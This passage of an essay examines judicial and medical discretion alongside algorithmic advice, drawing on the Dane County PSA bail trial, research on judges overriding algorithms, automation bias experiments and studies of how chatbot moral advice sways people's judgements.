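In courts and hospitals, the dispute about codes becomes a dispute about *discretion*, the freedom to depart from a rule when it gives a bad result. Aristotle defended this freedom, which he called *equity*. Laws have to be general, so they sometimes fail in cases the lawmaker did not foresee. An equitable judge then decides as the lawmaker would have. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of a law against wounding someone with iron. A man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring breaks the letter of this law, although the law was not meant to cover such cases.

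The law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Saran found that language models often follow the law more strictly than judges do, and Posner has suggested that this may be a weakness. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

But the judges' decisions in the war crimes experiment do not look much like equity. Aristotle's judge could explain openly that the lawmakers were thinking of weapons, not rings, while the judges in the experiment gave no such explanation for treating the sympathetic defendant better. Anderson and colleagues had the same worry about Ross's theory, that an appeal to intuition can disguise a preference.

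Samuel Johnson, quoted in *Virtues and rules*, thought that people gladly accept rules to escape "the Tyranny of Caprice and Chance". Asylum seekers might welcome rules for this reason, because their chances can depend on which judge hears the case.

Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in five cases out of 100. Judges with discretion correct four of these, but they may also depart from the rule in some of the 95 cases where it is right. If they do so more than four times, discretion causes more mistakes than it corrects. Judges therefore have to be very selective, just as Meehl's expert should overrule the formula for a broken leg but not for every hunch.

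A court can make judges' discretion safer by requiring a written reason for each departure and checking whether the departures favour particular groups. A judge may invent a respectable reason for one sympathetic ruling, but a pattern of favouritism across hundreds of rulings is harder to hide.

Posner gives a different reason for keeping human judges in very close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His point seems to be that a person can take part in the argument that follows. It cannot be that people decide such cases better, because a coin is no more accurate when a person flips it.

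### When there is no single right answer

A case may also be close because the values at stake have no common scale, which philosophers call *incommensurability*. Suppose a patient must choose between five years with a clear mind and ten years with a failing memory, and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding one month to the five years should make that option better, but she may still think neither is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options.

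Someone choosing between a longer life and a clearer mind may think that neither option is better overall, and that a small improvement to one would not change this. A program that gives each option a single number cannot represent that view. If the numbers differ, one option ranks higher, and if they are equal, any improvement to one option breaks the tie. A program that keeps separate scores for length of life and clarity of mind could report that neither option is better overall.

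Perhaps one option is better but the patient can't tell which, so an extra month would not remove her doubt. Her choices alone may not reveal which explanation is correct. But if the values are incommensurable, there is no single right verdict for a person or a machine to find. Incommensurability therefore gives no reason to prefer a human judge to a machine, or the reverse.

Most research on language models' moral answers nevertheless marks them as right or wrong. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that 52 of 69 studies compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. The three researchers argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so outside extreme cases there is usually no correct answer to match.

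A majority vote does not solve this problem, because a majority can contradict itself. Suppose three ethicists accept MedEthEx's rule but disagree about the facts of a case in which no significant benefit is at stake. In such a case, the rule requires trying again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause harm.

| | Is the refusal less than fully autonomous? | Would accepting it cause harm? | Try again? |
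|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three ethicists each answer consistently, but their majority answers break a rule that all three accept, so a program trained on those answers would learn from contradictory answers.

Snoswell and colleagues propose assessing whether a model is *reasonable* instead. A reasonable agent, in their view, does four things:

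- It reaches verdicts within an acceptable range.
- It justifies them with adequate reasons.
- It treats morally similar cases consistently.
- It makes only reasonable mistakes.

The review found 28 studies that assessed consistency and ten that assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. None investigated Afrouzi's concern, which is whether the reasons a model gives are the real basis for its verdict.

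The proposal still requires difficult judgements. A model could be consistently prejudiced and produce fluent justifications for its prejudice, so a lot depends on who sets the acceptable range. Researchers also have to decide which cases are morally similar, and Dancy would say that no general rule can settle this. But they can often agree that a particular detail, such as the day of the week on which a patient refuses treatment, makes no difference.

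This lets researchers compare machines with people even when nobody knows the right verdict. They could give doctors and a model the same pairs of cases, count how often each gives contradictory verdicts, and change the facts each cites as reasons to see whether the verdict changes. They could also test the doctors at the start and end of a shift.

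## Do people decide better when they are given the machine's answer?

In courts and hospitals, a person usually makes the final decision even when a machine recommends one. Anderson and colleagues wanted moral machines to start as advisers too, partly to win public acceptance. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, mention human agency and accountability as further reasons people still make many important decisions themselves.

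The machine's advice might lead to better decisions by combining the machine's consistency with the person's knowledge of facts missing from the record. But the person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a program that would apply its user's moral values instead of its designers'. The user would tell the program what matters to them, and it would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those values. For example, someone who wants to avoid meat from badly treated animals can't investigate every farm, but a program might be able to.

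Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the adviser on the *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge whom some philosophers use to define what is right. This observer knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. The traditional ideal observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the adviser's verdicts would depend on the user's values.

This partly answers the objection that somebody has to choose the weights, since the user chooses them. It could also help a person whose judgement varies. A doctor could decide on a quiet afternoon how much weight to give a patient's refusal of treatment, and the adviser would apply the same weight at the end of her night shift.

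But the adviser would apply a prejudice just as consistently, and many people's values are too vague to settle a hard case. The obvious way to build such an adviser today is with a language model, but language models don't reliably apply the same values when a question is reworded. Even a perfect adviser would help only if people used its advice well, and the best evidence on whether they would comes from a courtroom.

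### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail decisions. Court staff calculated this score, the PSA, for everyone at a first hearing. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them; otherwise the judge got none. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, so this worked much like tossing a coin.

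In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and usually heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Hearings typically took three to seven minutes (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

The table shows how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations in 1,891 cases.

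| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but according to the counts, that is how often the judge agreed with it without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, although the PSA recommended it in 36%. Seeing the score therefore seems to have made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others.

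To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers looked at two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then gets arrested for a new crime, which they could count directly. The other is imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which they could not observe. But random assignment made the two groups of cases alike, so about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Everyone in that share gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or unnecessary cash bail:

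$$\text{correct signature bonds} + \text{unnecessary cash bail} = \text{share who would stay out of trouble}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so if correct signature bonds rise by two percentage points, unnecessary cash bail must fall by two percentage points.

Imai and colleagues published a slightly earlier version of the data, in which correct signature bonds rose from 52.4% of cases without the printout to 53.1% with it. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, mistakes fell by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly found no significant change in either kind of mistake.

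They consider their estimates relatively precise. But a rough calculation from the earlier counts gives a 95% interval from about nine points fewer mistakes to about six points more, so a useful improvement is still possible.

### The score on its own

The PSA never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could still compare it with the judge. In 195 cases, the judge gave a signature bond without seeing the PSA, which recommended cash bail. The researchers know what these people did afterwards. If, for example, 120 of them stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have led to 120 unnecessary cash bails that the judge avoided.

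In another 89 cases the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA would not have. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. But even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the PSA would still have imposed 31 more unnecessary cash bails than the judge.

Using a more elaborate version of this reasoning, the researchers found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge alone, especially on non-white people. The difference in signature bonds followed by a new crime was mostly not significant. They concluded that the judge alone was better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. If it is less bad than that, it is unclear from the data which was better.

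The PSA may have done worse partly because its recommendations were stricter. They depend on cut-offs the county chose, and more lenient cut-offs might have produced better recommendations from the same scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that the judge could predict people's behaviour better than the PSA.

The result also depends largely on one court commissioner, Jason Hanson, who held the overwhelming majority of the hearings. Another judge might have used the same printout much better or much worse. The trial covered one score in one county, and the 1,891 cases were only about 40% of those enrolled.

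### Why did the printout make so little difference?

The trial's final report covers all 30 months of cases and follows each person for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of that report, confirms that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not.

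The printout did not significantly change the share of cases that led to a new crime, which was 28% with it and 27% without it. It also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low scores. Second, bail barely affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much crime through bail decisions, though they could have spared some people unnecessary bail.

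Hanson's habits may also have reduced the effect. He paid most attention to the score for missed court dates and the facts behind it, and less to the recommendation. He also thought that getting used to the PSA let him partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. If he guessed well, the PSA influenced both groups and the trial underestimated its effect.

Hanson believed that the PSA improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". He told one of the researchers that he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or jail time. The final report found no such effect, so a user's confidence in a tool is poor evidence that it works.

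However, the printout may have made decisions more consistent. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the printout was available. A court that wants to treat similar cases alike might value this even if crime stays the same. But some of the lost variation may have been a sensible response to differences between defendants.

Studies without random assignment look more favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review of 22 such studies, which found that risk tools slightly reduced both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half had a serious risk of bias. Dane County shows how such bias can arise. Around the time it introduced the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing and began sending text message reminders of court dates. A researcher who compared only the years before and after might have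 credited the PSA with the effects of the reminders.

### When judges overrule the machine

A judge can improve on an algorithm's recommendation only by overruling it. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides by the 62 bail judges described earlier. They reported that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

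To see what "no better than random" means, suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, 20 of whom would misbehave if released. A judge overrules it and jails ten of them. If she had picked those ten at random, about two would have been among the 20. If her own choices also include only two, she has jailed eight people unnecessarily and shown no skill in choosing them.

Besides using facts that the algorithm lacked, the better judges seem to have reacted less strongly to striking events. But this explanation is tentative, because only about six of the 62 judges (10%) were in this group.

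These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. Hanson may resemble the successful minority, or the algorithm that Angelova and colleagues studied may have been better than the PSA. A court therefore can't assume that its judges should defer to its score. It could check by recording every override and, where the judge released someone against the recommendation, what that person did next. For people the judge jailed, it would need an indirect method like those in the bail studies.

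Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the judge should follow the PSA only when the person had fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, as well as a warning for violence. Rambachan's simulation in New York similarly favoured using an algorithm at the extremes of risk. But in Dane County, limiting the printout to people with those scores and that warning would have prevented only about one mistake in every 100 cases.

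Some overrides may reflect different values rather than bad predictions. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but neither reoffending nor imprisonment fell detectably. This was partly because judges were often lenient with young offenders, whom the score rated as high-risk. They may have underestimated how often young people reoffend, or thought that young people deserve less punishment.

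Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give black offenders longer sentences, which suggests that bias explains some of the departures. Forbidding all overrides would prevent this, but it would also stop judges from showing mercy to young offenders.

### Does advice help people who are tired or rushed?

A judge who follows every recommendation adds nothing to the machine's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, for example by accepting a wrong recommendation without checking it. Tired or hurried people might be especially prone to this because checking takes time and effort, which would make the advice riskiest when they most need help.

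Relying heavily on a machine can sometimes be reasonable, however. Suppose a doctor is right in 85% of cases when rested and 70% when exhausted, and a machine is right in 80%. If she always follows the machine, she will do better than she would alone when exhausted, but worse than she would alone when rested. To do better than her rested self, she has to recognise at least some of the machine's errors.

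Experiments on automation bias have produced mixed results:

- **Workload.** In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch for failures in an automated system during a simulated flight. People noticed failures easily when this was their only task, but missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel.
- **Interruptions.** In 2017 David Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation. Correct computer alerts reduced their errors and incorrect ones increased them. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases made the automation bias worse.
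- **Time pressure.** In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the experts lean more heavily on the wrong advice.
- **Lack of sleep.** In 2011 Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey tested people on a simulated control-room task during the day, and again at night after more than 20 hours awake. Automated advice helped the sleepy participants keep up their performance. They were also *more* careful about checking it than they had been during the day, but did worse on a secondary task.

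The sleep experiment is the most encouraging for moral calculation because it suggests that good advice can protect an exhausted person's decisions. But its participants knew they were in an unusual state and may have made a special effort, which a doctor at the end of an ordinary night shift might not make. All four experiments also used technical tasks with right answers, and checking a moral recommendation is different. A pathologist can count the cells again, but someone who doubts advice about a dying patient has to think the problem through.

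Judges seem more likely to ignore an algorithm's advice than to accept it blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the score's influence declined over time. Laboratory studies with ordinary people also show modest effects. In one, participants changed their prediction of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In another, participants who saw an algorithm's predictions became more accurate but still did worse than the algorithm alone.

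### How much does moral advice sway people?

People may be more open to a machine's moral advice than judges are to a risk score. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it argued sometimes for it and sometimes against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers before asking them to judge a trolley dilemma.

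The advice shifted people's judgements towards whichever position it supported, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% of them said they would have given the same judgement without it.

Inconsistent advice can therefore add noise to people's decisions. Suppose half of people would divert the trolley without advice. If advice in favour raises this to 60% and advice against lowers it to 40%, and people receive each kind equally often, half will still divert it on average. A researcher who looked only at the average would see no effect, but for up to one person in five, the decision would depend on which answer the model gave.

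*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared AI advice with human advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in how much they swayed people. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, advice to respect rights and duties made people more likely to respect them, but utilitarian advice had little effect. In twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice swayed people. When an AI and a person gave conflicting advice, participants relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it.

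One possible safeguard is to have people decide before they see the advice. Participants in Wolff's fourth study did this and could then change their minds. Many still switched when the advice opposed their first choice, especially in everyday dilemmas. But deciding first leaves a record of what the person thought, so a hospital could see how often its doctors change their decisions after seeing the machine's advice.

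Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort. This is plausible, but the advice in the first study came with an explanation, and some participants may have found the reasons convincing. Changing one's mind for a good reason is an improvement, unlike changing it to avoid thinking. The experiments measured only whether the advice changed people's decisions, so they can't show whether it improved them.

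### Better decisions and accepted ones

A court might also add a human reviewer to make the public more willing to accept a machine's decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and a human made the rest after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

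People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. Adding a human reviewer, even one who barely examined the recommendation, closed this gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

This supports Anderson and colleagues' view that the public would accept advisers more readily than machines that decide alone. But a reviewer who approves everything corrects none of the machine's mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. For example, a court could replace its judges with a poor scoring system and face few complaints because it paid someone to sign the results.

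The participants may have had a good reason to prefer a reviewer. A named person can answer for a decision, and a defendant can ask that person to reconsider it. But this is worth little if the reviewer spends ten seconds on each case. A defendant could better judge the review from how often the reviewer had changed recommendations and how often those changes had been right.
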